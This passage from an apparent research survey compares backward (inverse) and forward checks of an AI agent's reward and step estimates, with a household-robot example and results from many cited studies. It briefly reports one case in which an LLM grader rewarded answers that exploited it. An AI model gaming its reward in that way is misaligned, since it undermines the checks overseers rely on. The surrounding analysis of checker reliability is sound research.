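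| Missed | Correct prediction, wrong value | The model correctly predicts that the robot will reach the fridge, but rates this as major progress. | The action is easy to recover, whatever its score. | Argument, indirect experiment (vision-language agent) |
| Missed | Goal misread in both directions | The model takes "heat the soup" to mean "put the soup in the microwave". | A plan that never starts the microwave still reaches the misread goal. | Argument |
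| Missed | Side effect with no trace of the action | The robot puts the dish in but spills soup on the floor. | The dish's new position is enough to identify the action. | Argument |
| Missed | Hidden state | The soup steams, but the middle is still cold. | No observation includes the temperature in the middle. | Argument |
| Missed | False story that is coherent both ways | The agent's notes wrongly describe the door as open. | The forward and backward answers both rely on the notes. | Argument |
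| False alarm | Two actions with the same effect | "Press start" and "add 30 seconds" both start the microwave. | The inverse model may name the other button. | Argument |
| False alarm | Action that rightly changes nothing | The robot looks at the display to see how much time is left. | The unchanged kitchen also fits "wait". | Argument |
| False alarm | Rare but real outcome | The robot pushes the dish against the shut door, and a loose latch springs open. | An open door fits "open microwave" much better. | Argument |

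Only one of the twelve entries rests directly on an experiment, and it used game footage, not a language model's reward estimates.

### Errors that leave a trace

The direct evidence comes from the Minecraft inverse model that Ye and colleagues used. It reacted to missing cracks in a tree trunk and distinguished "forward" from "sprint", although the frames for the two actions barely differ. A program that only compared predicted frames with real ones might treat such a small difference as noise.

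*Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) shows that in robot navigation, a predicted image can look accurate without following the commanded motion. The researchers compared video predictions made with the released action inputs, which misrepresented the robot's motion, with predictions made with repaired inputs. The repair brought the predictions 1.39 meters closer to the true path and improved them in 18 of 20 runs. The researchers also trained an inverse model, which seems well suited to finding such a fault, but it failed an accuracy check they had fixed in advance. Its error in estimating forward motion was 0.35 meters larger on generated frames than on real ones, and they couldn't separate its own errors from the video model's.

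Action recovery and comparison with real outcomes can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Since most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next, a forward model can have fairly low error even if it ignores the action. *AD-WM* (2026) discourages this by training a forward model so that a second network can recover the action from its predictions. Training on observed outcomes keeps those predictions realistic. Without it, the forward model could make the action recoverable by predicting a recognizable but invented effect.

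Real agents do invent effects and ignore preconditions. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of each. In ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, an agent tried to move a glass cup into a closed oven. The move failed, but the agent had planned several actions in advance and went on to switch the oven on. In a simulated home with camera images, another agent tried to pick up a pear that wasn't there.

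Their own system caught both errors with a forward comparison. The agent writes down what it expects each action to do, and if the observation doesn't match, it replaces the rest of the plan. The two cases therefore show that these errors occur and leave evidence, but not whether a backward question would catch them. In the oven case, the environment's message even gave the reason for the failure, so it didn't have to be inferred.

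There is indirect evidence that the check catches invented effects. The vision-language agent of Liu and colleagues wasted fewer moves after training with a backward reward. This evidence is weak because, in Sokoban, even a perfect inverse model can sometimes identify a failed push and reward it.

The wording of the question probably affects whether the check catches ignored preconditions. *AgentV-RL* (2026), a method for checking written solutions, divides its backward check into two stages. The model first works back from the conclusion and lists what needs checking, including hidden assumptions, without deciding whether anything is correct. It then checks the items on the list. In the kitchen example, the first stage might list "the door was open" and "the dish was in the robot's hand", and the second would compare both with the record. Making the list first could keep a model from leaving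 out a requirement because it already assumes the step worked.

CoREn's prompt about misplaced steps is meant to catch plans whose steps are in the wrong order, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many such plans it found.

### Errors that leave no trace

An action can be perfectly recoverable from the change of state and still be useless. Liu and colleagues' agent solved fewer puzzles when the backward reward was weighted too heavily, which suggests this problem. The backward question about eventual success covers more than the change of state, so it can catch some wrong values.

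The check misses side effects because the inverse model uses only the part of the scene around the agent, which is also why it needs few inputs. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified setting with linear dynamics and random noise. A forward model has to learn from the whole scene and the action, which together contain $d_s + d_a$ numbers. The inverse model needs only the part of the scene around the agent, before and after the action, or $2d_z$ numbers. If 200 numbers describe the kitchen, 4 describe the action, and 10 describe the gripper and the dish, the forward model has 204 inputs and the inverse model has 20.

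With fewer inputs, the inverse model can learn from fewer labeled examples, and random changes elsewhere in the kitchen don't affect it. According to their analysis, inverse checking helps most when the scene is large, the surroundings are noisy, the action has a clear effect, and labeled data is scarce. But the check ignores the other 190 numbers, so soup on the floor can't affect the result. Giving the inverse model the whole scene might not help, because it can ignore the floor if the dish already identifies the action.

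Asking more backward questions won't reveal a misread goal if the model misreads the instruction the same way each time. Recorded success or failure can reveal it, because the environment scores the run against the real goal. Similarly, an agent whose notes wrongly describe the door as open needs a new observation of the door. Hidden state is harder to check because a better checker can't recover information missing from all the observations, so the robot would need a thermometer or would have to stir the soup.

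### Correct steps that the check flags

False alarms mostly occur when the conditions for recovering an action fail, for example when different actions have similar effects or there is too much noise. Chu and colleagues add that the errors of inverse models accumulate at the edges of the training data, where a forward model most needs reliable correction. This makes false alarms more likely for rare outcomes. If no recorded run includes a loose latch, the inverse model has no example of the door opening when a dish is pushed, and it will probably flag that step with confidence.

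A system can avoid some false alarms by not checking certain actions. Zhu and colleagues skip actions whose results the agent can't predict, such as looking around or walking to a new place. On average, their system skipped 64% of actions in text environments and 59% in environments with images. Checking every action on ALFWorld didn't reduce the agent's success rate, which was 94.78%, but the needless checks and new plans raised its weighted token use from 2.45 million to 3.96 million. A false alarm in a reward signal could do more damage, because it would teach the policy to avoid a good action.

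However, the forward and backward checks don't need to skip the same actions. When a robot walks to the sofa, it can't predict what will be lying there, so a forward comparison would often fail. An inverse model could still recover "go to sofa" from the new surroundings. "Look" and "wait" are harder for an inverse model to distinguish because both can lead to the same scene.

### Comparing each score with later scores

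*Temporal-difference* training looks for errors in the scores themselves. If $V(s_t)$ is the estimated chance of success at step $t$, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With no reward before the end and no discounting, this error should average zero. Suppose a model gives 0.8 when the robot arrives at the fridge and 0.2 when it walks away empty-handed. One drop could be bad luck, but if it happens in run after run, 0.8 is probably too high. An inverse model would miss this problem because it would correctly predict "go to fridge" every time.

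Conversely, if the model wrongly believes the dish went through the shut door, it may rate every later state at 0.8. Those scores stay consistent until the run fails, but the action question could expose the mistake immediately, because the scene hasn't changed.

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied temporal-difference training to a model that scores the steps of written math solutions. Each step's training target combines its reward with the model's score for a later step. The average error between consecutive steps was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a conventional step scorer. The training was meant to reduce this error, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked.

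Picking out correct solutions is the better test of the scores, and TDRM mostly made small gains over the conventional scorer. With 1,024 candidate solutions per problem, TDRM chose a correct one on 58.4% of MATH-500 problems and the conventional scorer on 56.2%. When the candidates came from another language model, the figures were 45.6% and 44.8%, but with only 128 of those candidates TDRM did slightly worse.

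It is less clear that agreement between scores caused the 58.4% result, which comes from the version that looks one step ahead. In the published formulas, a correct step earns a reward of at least 1, and the target is capped at 1. Unless the code differs from the formulas, the one-step target for a correct step is therefore always 1, and later scores have no effect on it.

Zhang and colleagues also used the step scores in reinforcement learning, combined with a reward for the correct final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.6% on five math tests with the combined reward and 44.9% with the answer reward alone. The combination worked best when the step scores had a weight of only 0.2. The published algorithm uses just one step score per solution, from the next-to-last step, so these results don't show how well the method would work as a reward at every step.

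*Temporally coherent reward modeling*, which Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, introduces, makes scores agree within a single written answer. Reward models for chatbots usually learn from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and training uses only the score at the last token. The scores before that are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties:

$$\sum_{k} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k} \big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

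Here $r_k$ is the score after token $k$, and $r_K$ is the final score. The first penalty pulls every score toward the final one, and the second pulls each score toward the next. In both, sg means training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. In theory, each score becomes the average final score of answers that begin with the same tokens, although Nikulkov found that this holds only approximately.

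The effect is large in big models. Given the first half of each of two answers, a 32-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1% with standard training. Its accuracy on complete answers hardly changed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a math solution, the method scored 44.9. The best comparable method without step labels scored 43.2, and a much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

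In one example, an answer lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be correct. The score can recover even though the list is still wrong because it forecasts the final rating, and a list with one error may be rated higher than one that is wrong from that point on.

For a household agent, this method could catch the spilled soup. If the final score penalizes the spill, training lowers the scores from the spill onward, while an inverse model would only confirm that the robot put the dish in. But the model produces the final score itself, so if that score is based on the wrong conclusion that the soup is hot, training moves the earlier scores toward the same mistake. A backward question about the real outcome of the failed push could still expose the mistake.

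### Comparing the predicted state with the observed one

A more direct check compares the prediction with the observed outcome. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses this comparison as a training reward. The agent reasons about an action and writes down the next state it expects. A separate embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures the distance between the predicted and observed states. The reward is 1 if the distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training does not require a record of which tasks succeeded.

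This raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. A control that used the same data but rewarded only correct formatting reached just 15.1%, so the gain came from predicting states. On τ² Bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, success rose from 31.9% to 38.8% and invalid tool calls fell from 24.90% to 8.84%. With ordinary training on task success added afterward, the agent reached 87.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for task-success training alone. For text-based agents, these results are stronger evidence than any result for backward questions, although they concern training an agent, not checking reward estimates.

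The comparison has to be reliable. When a large language model graded the predictions on a continuous scale, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, and the researchers found cases where it rewarded answers that exploited it. Embeddings seem to be enough for simple text. Zhu and colleagues also used them, and their comparison made no mistakes on 300 hand-labeled pairs from ALFWorld. For camera images, they used a vision-language model with 89% precision and 87% recall. There is still no comparable measurement for backward questions about agents' steps.

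Comparing the predicted state with the observed one catches errors in the details of an outcome. Suppose the robot opens a cupboard that was predicted to contain a dish, but the cupboard is empty. The comparison reveals the error, but an inverse model misses it because it still correctly infers the action, "open cupboard."

The check can fail when nothing happens. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) studied two robot models that predict both actions and future images, and scored each run by how closely the predicted images matched the real ones. The scores separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures overstate how well the method works in general, because they cover only tasks in which successful runs had higher average scores than failed ones.

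In other tasks, such as turning on a faucet, failed runs scored higher than successful ones. The robot had stalled, and the model correctly predicted an almost motionless scene. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. A backward question might help because a motionless scene fits "wait" better than "turn on faucet". The same answer would be a false alarm if the robot had good reason to stand still, so the checker would also need to know whether the action was supposed to change anything.

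## Do models reason backward more reliably than forward?

A backward check is most useful when the backward answer is more reliable than the forward prediction it tests. Which is more reliable depends on the task. Models are usually better at inferring an action from the states before and after it than at predicting the next state. But they are often worse at planning backward from a goal than at planning forward from the starting point.

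### Why an action can be easier to infer than a state

The theoretical case comes from the simplified setting that Liu and colleagues analyze in *World Action Verifier*, where the inverse model needs only the part of the scene around the agent. Both models learn from the same $n$ recorded transitions. To put both errors on one scale, the researchers apply the inferred action under the true dynamics and measure how far it shifts the next state. They prove a lower bound on the ratio of the average errors:

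$$\frac{\text{forward error}}{\text{inverse error}} \ge D \times N \times S$$

The three factors stand for dimension, noise and sample size.

The dimension factor is

$$D = \frac{d_s\,(d_s+d_a)}{2\,d_a\,d_z}$$

In the earlier kitchen example, $d_s$ was 200, $d_a$ was 4 and $d_z$ was 10. The forward model therefore has 10.2 times as many inputs as the inverse model and 50 times as many outputs (200 instead of 4), so $D = 10.2 \times 50 = 510$.

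The noise factor is $N = \sigma_s^2 / (\lambda^2 \sigma_a^2)$, where $\sigma_s$ is the size of random changes in the next state, $\sigma_a$ is the remaining uncertainty about the action once its effect is visible, and $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which an error in the action can be multiplied when it becomes an error in the state. With $\sigma_s = 0.2$, $\sigma_a = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, $N$ is 4.

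The sample-size factor is

$$S = \frac{n-1-2d_z}{n-1-d_s-d_a}$$

and the proof requires enough transitions to keep both parts of this fraction positive. With 300 transitions $S$ is $279/95 \approx 2.9$, because 300 examples are barely enough to fit a model with 204 inputs. With 2,000 transitions it falls to 1.1. Multiplying the three factors gives a minimum ratio of about 6,000 with 300 transitions and about 2,200 with 2,000.

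We shouldn't expect ratios like these in a real kitchen. The factor of 50 comes from averaging a small error in the action over all 200 numbers in the scene. The comparison also measures each model against the best possible model of its kind, so it ignores any ambiguity that even the best inverse model can't resolve, such as between waiting and pushing against a shut door. The noise factor is fragile too. The setting adds equal noise to every number in the state, including the 10 that the inverse model uses, so more noise would also make the action harder to infer.

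Liu and colleagues tested the three factors separately in MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which an agent moves keys, balls and boxes using seven actions. They trained both models on 400 to 2,000 labeled examples from scenes with six objects. The inverse model was more accurate at every amount of data, and the gap was largest when data was scarce. As objects were added, up to 14 per scene, the forward model's accuracy fell quickly while the inverse model's stayed stable. Floor tiles that changed color at random reduced only the forward model's accuracy.

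These tests agree with the theory, but they overstate how well the inverse model predicts. To score it, the researchers executed its inferred action in the simulator and compared the resulting state with the true one. The inverse model only had to choose among seven actions, and the simulator computed the resulting state, whereas the forward model had to predict the changes itself. The inverse model also saw the real next state, which corresponds to the favorable case for backward verification, where the environment has already returned the outcome.

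An inverse model may also work better in new situations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the training data shows a robot moving a knife through the air and touching an apple by hand, but never slicing an apple, so the forward model has no example of what slicing does to one. The inverse model can still recognize the arm movement if contact with the apple doesn't change how the arm moves.

### Keeping the inverse model away from unrealistic states

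The obvious way to use an inverse model is to choose an action, let the forward model predict the result, and check whether the inverse model recovers the action. Ye and colleagues did this in their Minecraft experiments, but Liu and colleagues warn that this order can be brittle. When labeled data is scarce, the forward model is often the least reliable part of the system, and its mistakes can produce states unlike any in the training data, which make the inverse model's answers unreliable too. For example, a blurred dish halfway through a microwave door may not resemble the effect of any action.

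Their remedy is to run the forward model last. A generator trained on videos without action labels proposes several plausible future states. For each state, the inverse model infers an action that would lead to it, and the forward model predicts what that action would do. If the prediction differs from the proposed state, the forward model probably has something to learn. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state and adds the outcome to the training data.

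On six simulated robot tasks, with 200 training samples each, this method produced forward models with prediction errors 11% to 21% lower than those of the best method without an inverse model. Part of the gain came from restricting the inverse model to a few relevant features, since errors were 4% to 15% higher without that restriction. Liu and colleagues report that their method needs about half as much data across nine tasks, including three in MiniGrid. In the abstract, they also report a gain of over 22% in policy performance, but in the results section they link a gain of about 22% to new objects and interactions.

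The remedy doesn't transfer directly to reward estimates. Liu and colleagues want to find actions worth trying, so they can let the generator propose the outcomes. A reward check starts with a particular action and predicted outcome, such as the dish passing through a shut door. A good generator would never propose that outcome, so the cycle might never test it. It would be more practical to reject implausible predictions first and run the inverse model only on the rest.

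### Sorting actions and sorting images

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared forward and backward reasoning in vision-language models, using 8,972 questions built from 29 activities in a household simulator. In the forward task, the model sees the first image and the actions in the correct order, and has to sort the later images. In the inverse task, it sees the images in the correct order and has to sort the actions. The table shows pairwise accuracy, the percentage of neighboring steps that fit together, for sequences of three and ten images.

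| | Forward, 3 | Inverse, 3 | Forward, 10 | Inverse, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 46.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 37.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 85.1 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.8 | 63.6 | 18.1 | 40.2 |
| Idefics3-8B | 60.2 | 47.4 | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| Humans | 93.6 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

Most models did better on the inverse task, and for the strongest ones the gap grew as sequences got longer. However, Idefics3 did worse on the inverse task at every length, and GPT-5 mini and two Qwen models did worse on it with three images. Humans did about equally well in both directions. The models date from 2025, so current ones may score much higher, and the gap may have changed.

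With ten images, the model has to sort nine items in either direction, so the number of possible answers can't explain the gap. The inverse task has an advantage because the images are already in order, so the model can work out what changed between each neighboring pair and match each change to an action separately. In the forward task, it has to find each next image in turn, and one misplaced image can break the match with the actions before and after it.

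The model also sorts written actions in the inverse task but images in the forward task, so a model that handles text better would do better on the inverse task even if direction made no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models are better at reasoning backward through text than at simulating future images. A version with written observations would help separate the effect of direction from the effect of format.

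Sorting is also much easier than naming an action from scratch. The model can rely on every listed action having happened once, so it can place the obvious ones first and find the others by elimination. An agent's checker can't assume this. The questions also describe actions by their effects, such as an object entering the robot's grasp. They include only moments when something visibly changed, so a failed attempt to put a dish through a shut door would never appear.

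The advantage also appeared in real videos, but it nearly disappeared when the number of images rose from four to ten. On 960 questions from three scenes, InternVL3.5-241B had a pairwise accuracy of 88.3% on the inverse task and 67.8% on the forward task with four images, but only 26.9% and 25.7% with ten. A checker that has to explain a long run all at once may therefore lose most of the benefit. Checking one transition at a time avoids this problem, as long as the agent records the intermediate states.

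### Naming an action between two images

Models need training when they have no list to sort. In *Can VLMs Predict Future States?*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2025) first tested nine vision-language models on pairs of images with a description of the action between them. They compared the probability each model gave to the real description or next image with the probability it gave to an altered example. In most cases, the models gave the higher probability to the real example only about half the time, as expected by chance. Even the best model gave the true action a higher probability than a random one only 60% of the time.

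Fine-tuning greatly raised scores for naming actions. For the model Chameleon, BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.00 to 0.20, and a measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.05 to 0.45. These scores don't measure how often the model named the right action, because BLEU also penalizes correct answers that use different words.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that learning to name an action is substantially easier than learning to predict the next image. That is plausible, but their scores for the two tasks can't be compared directly. They graded actions by similarity to a reference text, and had GPT-4o grade the predicted images on whether the edit succeeded and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

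They also used the inverse model to improve forward predictions. In one experiment, it labeled the actions in about 45 hours of video to create extra training data. Adding these videos and giving more weight during training to the parts of an image that move raised the average forward score by 13% for Chameleon and 7% for a second model. However, removing only the extra videos lowered Chameleon's score by just 0.09, from 3.43 to 3.34, averaged over three runs.

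In another experiment, the inverse model chose among up to eight predicted images. This improved results on most sets of real-world examples, but adding candidates didn't always help on the others. The researchers suspect the method works less well because both models started from the same base model.

### Recovering a hidden number

Written math problems allow a cleaner comparison because the forward and backward answers are both numbers. To make the backward version, a researcher hides a number in the question, supplies an answer, and asks for the missing number. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the example of finding the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Forward reasoning produced 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and the correct answer, 21, in only 16.

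The researchers then hid the 69. All ten backward attempts recovered it when given the answer 21, but all ten produced 75, the sum of 23, 25 and 27, when given 23. The backward test therefore favored the right answer even though the majority vote had chosen the wrong one.

Their method, FOBAR, combines the two results:

$$P(A) \propto P_F(A)^{1/2}\,P_B(A)^{1/2}$$

Here $P_F(A)$ is the share of forward attempts that gave answer $A$, and $P_B(A)$ is that answer's share of all successful recoveries. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems. In the "complex" rows, the prompt contains worked examples with more steps.

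| Model | Forward only | Backward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| text-davinci-003, complex | 83.2 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, complex | 86.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4, complex | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.9 |

The backward score did slightly better in five of the six rows, but most differences are below one point and the researchers didn't repeat the runs. Even the backward-only method needs forward reasoning to supply the candidate answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and complex examples, the majority vote failed on 505 problems. In 211 of these, no attempt had found the right answer, so backward reasoning couldn't repair them. FOBAR reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

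Averaged over the six sets, models recovered the hidden number about twice as often when the supplied answer was correct as when it was wrong. For a checker, this difference matters more than whether backward problems are easy in general. A model that recovered the number equally often in both cases would be useless as a checker, however accurate it was.

In an earlier experiment, the benefit of checking backward depended on the model and the baseline. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, also hid numbers and tried to recover them from candidate answers. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the check raised accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1% with the stronger of two models, but only from 13.8% to 13.9% with the weaker one. When the stronger model used a majority vote, adding the check raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%.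 In later tests by Jiang and colleagues, Weng, Zhu and colleagues' method usually did worse than a majority vote.

Some numbers in a problem can't be recovered from its answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the problem is to find her weekend earnings. Her Friday hours don't affect the answer. An agent's run can contain similar steps, since a model can't tell from the hot soup whether the robot first took a detour past the sofa. Jiang and colleagues argue that irrelevant numbers do little harm when ranking answers, because no candidate answer helps recover them. A check that judges one step without comparing candidates could flag the harmless detour as an error.

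### Planning backward from a goal

The clearest evidence against the idea that models generally reason more reliably backward than forward comes from planning. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) tested GPT-4o in both directions on finding the shortest path through a network, transforming a list of numbers, and rearranging stacks of colored blocks. To plan backward, the model had to write the steps from last to first.

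The researchers also tried flipping the problem by swapping the start and the goal. The model planned forward through the flipped problem and then reversed the plan. Every method allowed up to six attempts, and the model checked its own plans before choosing one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward and flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
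| Network with two-way links, 12 points | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |
| Network with one-way links, 12 points | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 80.0 |
| List of numbers (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Colored blocks | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

Flipping the problems removed most of the disadvantage, so they weren't much harder to solve backward. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model did worse backward because it generates text from left to right and learned mostly from forward examples. The prompt's layout may also matter, because it lists where each point leads. When links are one-way, a backward planner has to search the whole list to find what leads to the goal. Before planning through the flipped network, the model rewrites this list with every link reversed, which removes that difficulty.

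Planning backward from the goal can still help when there are fewer options near the goal than near the start. If a bedroom lies at the end of a long hallway, the last part of the route is obvious, while the first part could go many ways. Whether planning forward or backward, GPT-4o tended to do better when a standard search program needed fewer steps in that direction.

A weak backward planner could also be useful when combined with a forward one. On the network with one-way links, randomly mixing forward and backward attempts raised success from 62.5% to 76.0%, although backward planning alone reached only 29.0%. On the block problems, the same mixture lowered success from 39.5% to 27.0%. This may be because the model compared all the candidate plans at the end on the networks, but on the blocks it stopped as soon as it judged one plan correct, so a bad backward plan could end the search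 early.

Like the cycle test in *WorldCycle*, flipping assumes that every action can be undone, which limits its use for kitchen tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model, so current models may not have a disadvantage of the same size.

However, reasoning backward worked better in a study of logical proofs. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) describes a system that starts with the statement to be proved and looks for the facts it requires. This improved accuracy by 5.69% on average over a forward version with the same verification step, and by 8.17% on ProofWriter, a dataset with long chains of reasoning. The forward version tended to derive facts that the proof didn't need. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses backward reasoning to list the conditions an answer needs and find the ones missing from the problem. Asking what must have been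 true before the dish entered the microwave works in much the same way.

### Checking a solution from both ends

Checking a finished solution differs from producing one backward because the checker has every step available. *AgentV-RL* trains one model to check math solutions both forward and backward. The forward check follows the solution from the problem to the answer and tests whether each step supports the next. The backward check starts with the answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. Both checks can run short Python programs to verify calculations.

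The resulting 4-billion-parameter checker chose a correct solution for 79.0% of MATH500 problems when given 128 candidates per problem, compared with 72.4% for the model it was based on, without the new method. In an ablation, combining the forward and backward checks worked best, but each was competitive alone, which suggests that neither direction has a large advantage.

Better accuracy from combining forward and backward checks doesn't establish that the two catch different errors, because the combination also uses about twice the computation. A forward check used 4,114 tokens on average, a backward check 4,235, and the two together 8,349. The same study found that averaging the scores from several checks of a solution improves accuracy. A fairer comparison would set one forward and one backward check against two forward checks.

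### What makes one direction easier

The size of the answer space explains much of backward reasoning's advantage in MiniGrid, where the inverse model chooses among seven actions and the forward model predicts a scene. In the hidden-number tests, both answers are single numbers, and models perform about equally well in both directions. A backward question can also have the larger answer space. "What was the kitchen like before?" has many more possible answers than "Which of these four actions opened the door?"

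Giving the model a list of possible actions narrows its choices further, but it can make a checker look more capable than it is. A model that classifies known actions well may do badly when it has to describe an unexpected one. A household checker's list should include "wait", failed attempts and "none of these". Otherwise the model has to choose a successful action even when nothing happened.

Training can change how well models reason backward compared with forward. *MetaMath* (2023) reports that several models trained on math problems were much less accurate on backward questions, so it adds such questions to the training data. These follow the format in *Fill in the Blank* (2023), which gives the correct answer and hides one number from the problem. Reverse language models go further and are trained to predict each token from the ones that follow it.

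More recent training lets a model choose the direction itself. In *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model reasoned backward for 12% of its reasoning on GSM8K, 30% on MATH-500, and 79% on a set made up mainly of backward problems. Even for a model trained to use it, backward reasoning seems useful for some problems but not a better default.

The number of steps can favor either direction. Knowing the endpoint helps a proof system avoid irrelevant facts, but many sequences of actions could fill a long gap between two observations. For a household agent, backward reasoning is easiest over a single observed transition, when the model chooses from a short list of actions with visibly different effects. Reconstructing a whole run from a predicted final state has none of these advantages.

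## What happens when the backward reasoning is itself wrong?

A backward check can fail by passing a wrong estimate or by flagging a right one. Its *detection rate*, $d$, is the share of wrong estimates it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, $f$, is the share of right estimates it flags. These two rates, along with roughly how many estimates are wrong to begin with, determine whether the check is worth using as a filter.

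### The arithmetic of a fallible filter

Suppose a language model scores 100 steps and gets 20 of them wrong. A check that flags 70% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones removes 14 wrong scores and 8 right ones. Of the 78 that remain, 6 are wrong, or 7.7%. A weaker check that flags 30% of the wrong scores and 25% of the right ones removes 6 wrong scores and 20 right ones. Of the 74 that remain, 14 are wrong, or 18.9%, so discarding about a quarter of the scores barely lowers the error rate from the original 20%.

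If a share $w$ of the estimates is wrong at the start, the share that is wrong after filtering is

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d)+(1-w)(1-f)}$$

When the detection rate $d$ equals the false-alarm rate $f$, this reduces to $w$, and the check does no better than discarding estimates at random. We therefore can't judge a check by its 70% detection rate without also knowing its false-alarm rate.

| Wrong at the start | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong among those kept | Right among those discarded |
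|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 36% |
| 20% | 30% | 25% | 18.9% | 77% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 5% | 70% | 10% | 1.7% | 73% |

The last row applies the good check to a more accurate scorer. Most of the estimates the check discards are now correct, even though the check hasn't changed. As language models get better at estimating rewards, a check needs a lower false-alarm rate to remain useful.

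Whether to discard flagged estimates also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first example, the filter removes 14 wrong scores and 8 right ones, so it helps as long as losing a right score does less than 1.75 times as much harm as keeping a wrong one. The weaker check helps only if keeping a wrong score does more than 3.3 times as much harm as losing a right one. That might be true if a wrong reward could teach a robot something dangerous, but usually it would be better to leave the scores alone.

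Errors also compound over several steps. If a model reconstructs each earlier state correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole ten-step chain right only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A check that flags 10% of correct steps will flag at least one step in 65% of flawless ten-step runs, so a system that rejects any run with a flag would reject most of the flawless ones.

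### Mistakes that both directions share

These calculations assume that the check flags 70% of wrong scores, whatever caused them. That is unlikely when the same model makes both the prediction and the check. For example, if a model has wrongly learned that a microwave starts heating as soon as its door closes, it will reward "close microwave" and then name the same action when asked what made the soup hot, so the check will miss the error.

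Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong scores in the first example come from shared beliefs like this one, and the check never flags them. It still flags 70% of the other 10, so it removes 7 wrong scores, along with 8 right ones. Of the 85 scores that remain, 13 (15.3%) are wrong, about twice the earlier percentage. The detection rate falls from 70% to 35%.

Measurements suggest that this example isn't especially pessimistic, even for two different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. For two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

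$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10%, independent models share an error on 1% of false claims. The average correlation for the models' text answers was about 0.25, which raises this to 3.25%.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge the claims. Disagreement between two models' probes revealed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, close to the 35% detection rate in the example. The models were judging fixed claims, and the correlation between their errors may be higher when one model judges what another has written.

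Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are wrong. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models.

### Why training on the check is riskier than filtering with it

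Training on the check's results makes the policy produce more of whatever passes, including mistakes the check misses, whereas filtering only sorts existing estimates. A detection rate measured before training may therefore be out of date soon after training starts.

If the mistakes are random, training can tolerate many of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common training method in which a checker passes or fails each answer. They describe the checker by $J$, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong ones that pass. In the terms used here, $J = d - f$. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes during training at the rate

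$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. With a positive $J$, wrong answers gradually disappear. At zero, training has no direction, and below zero it makes the model worse. Experiments on writing Python code showed the same change of direction at zero.

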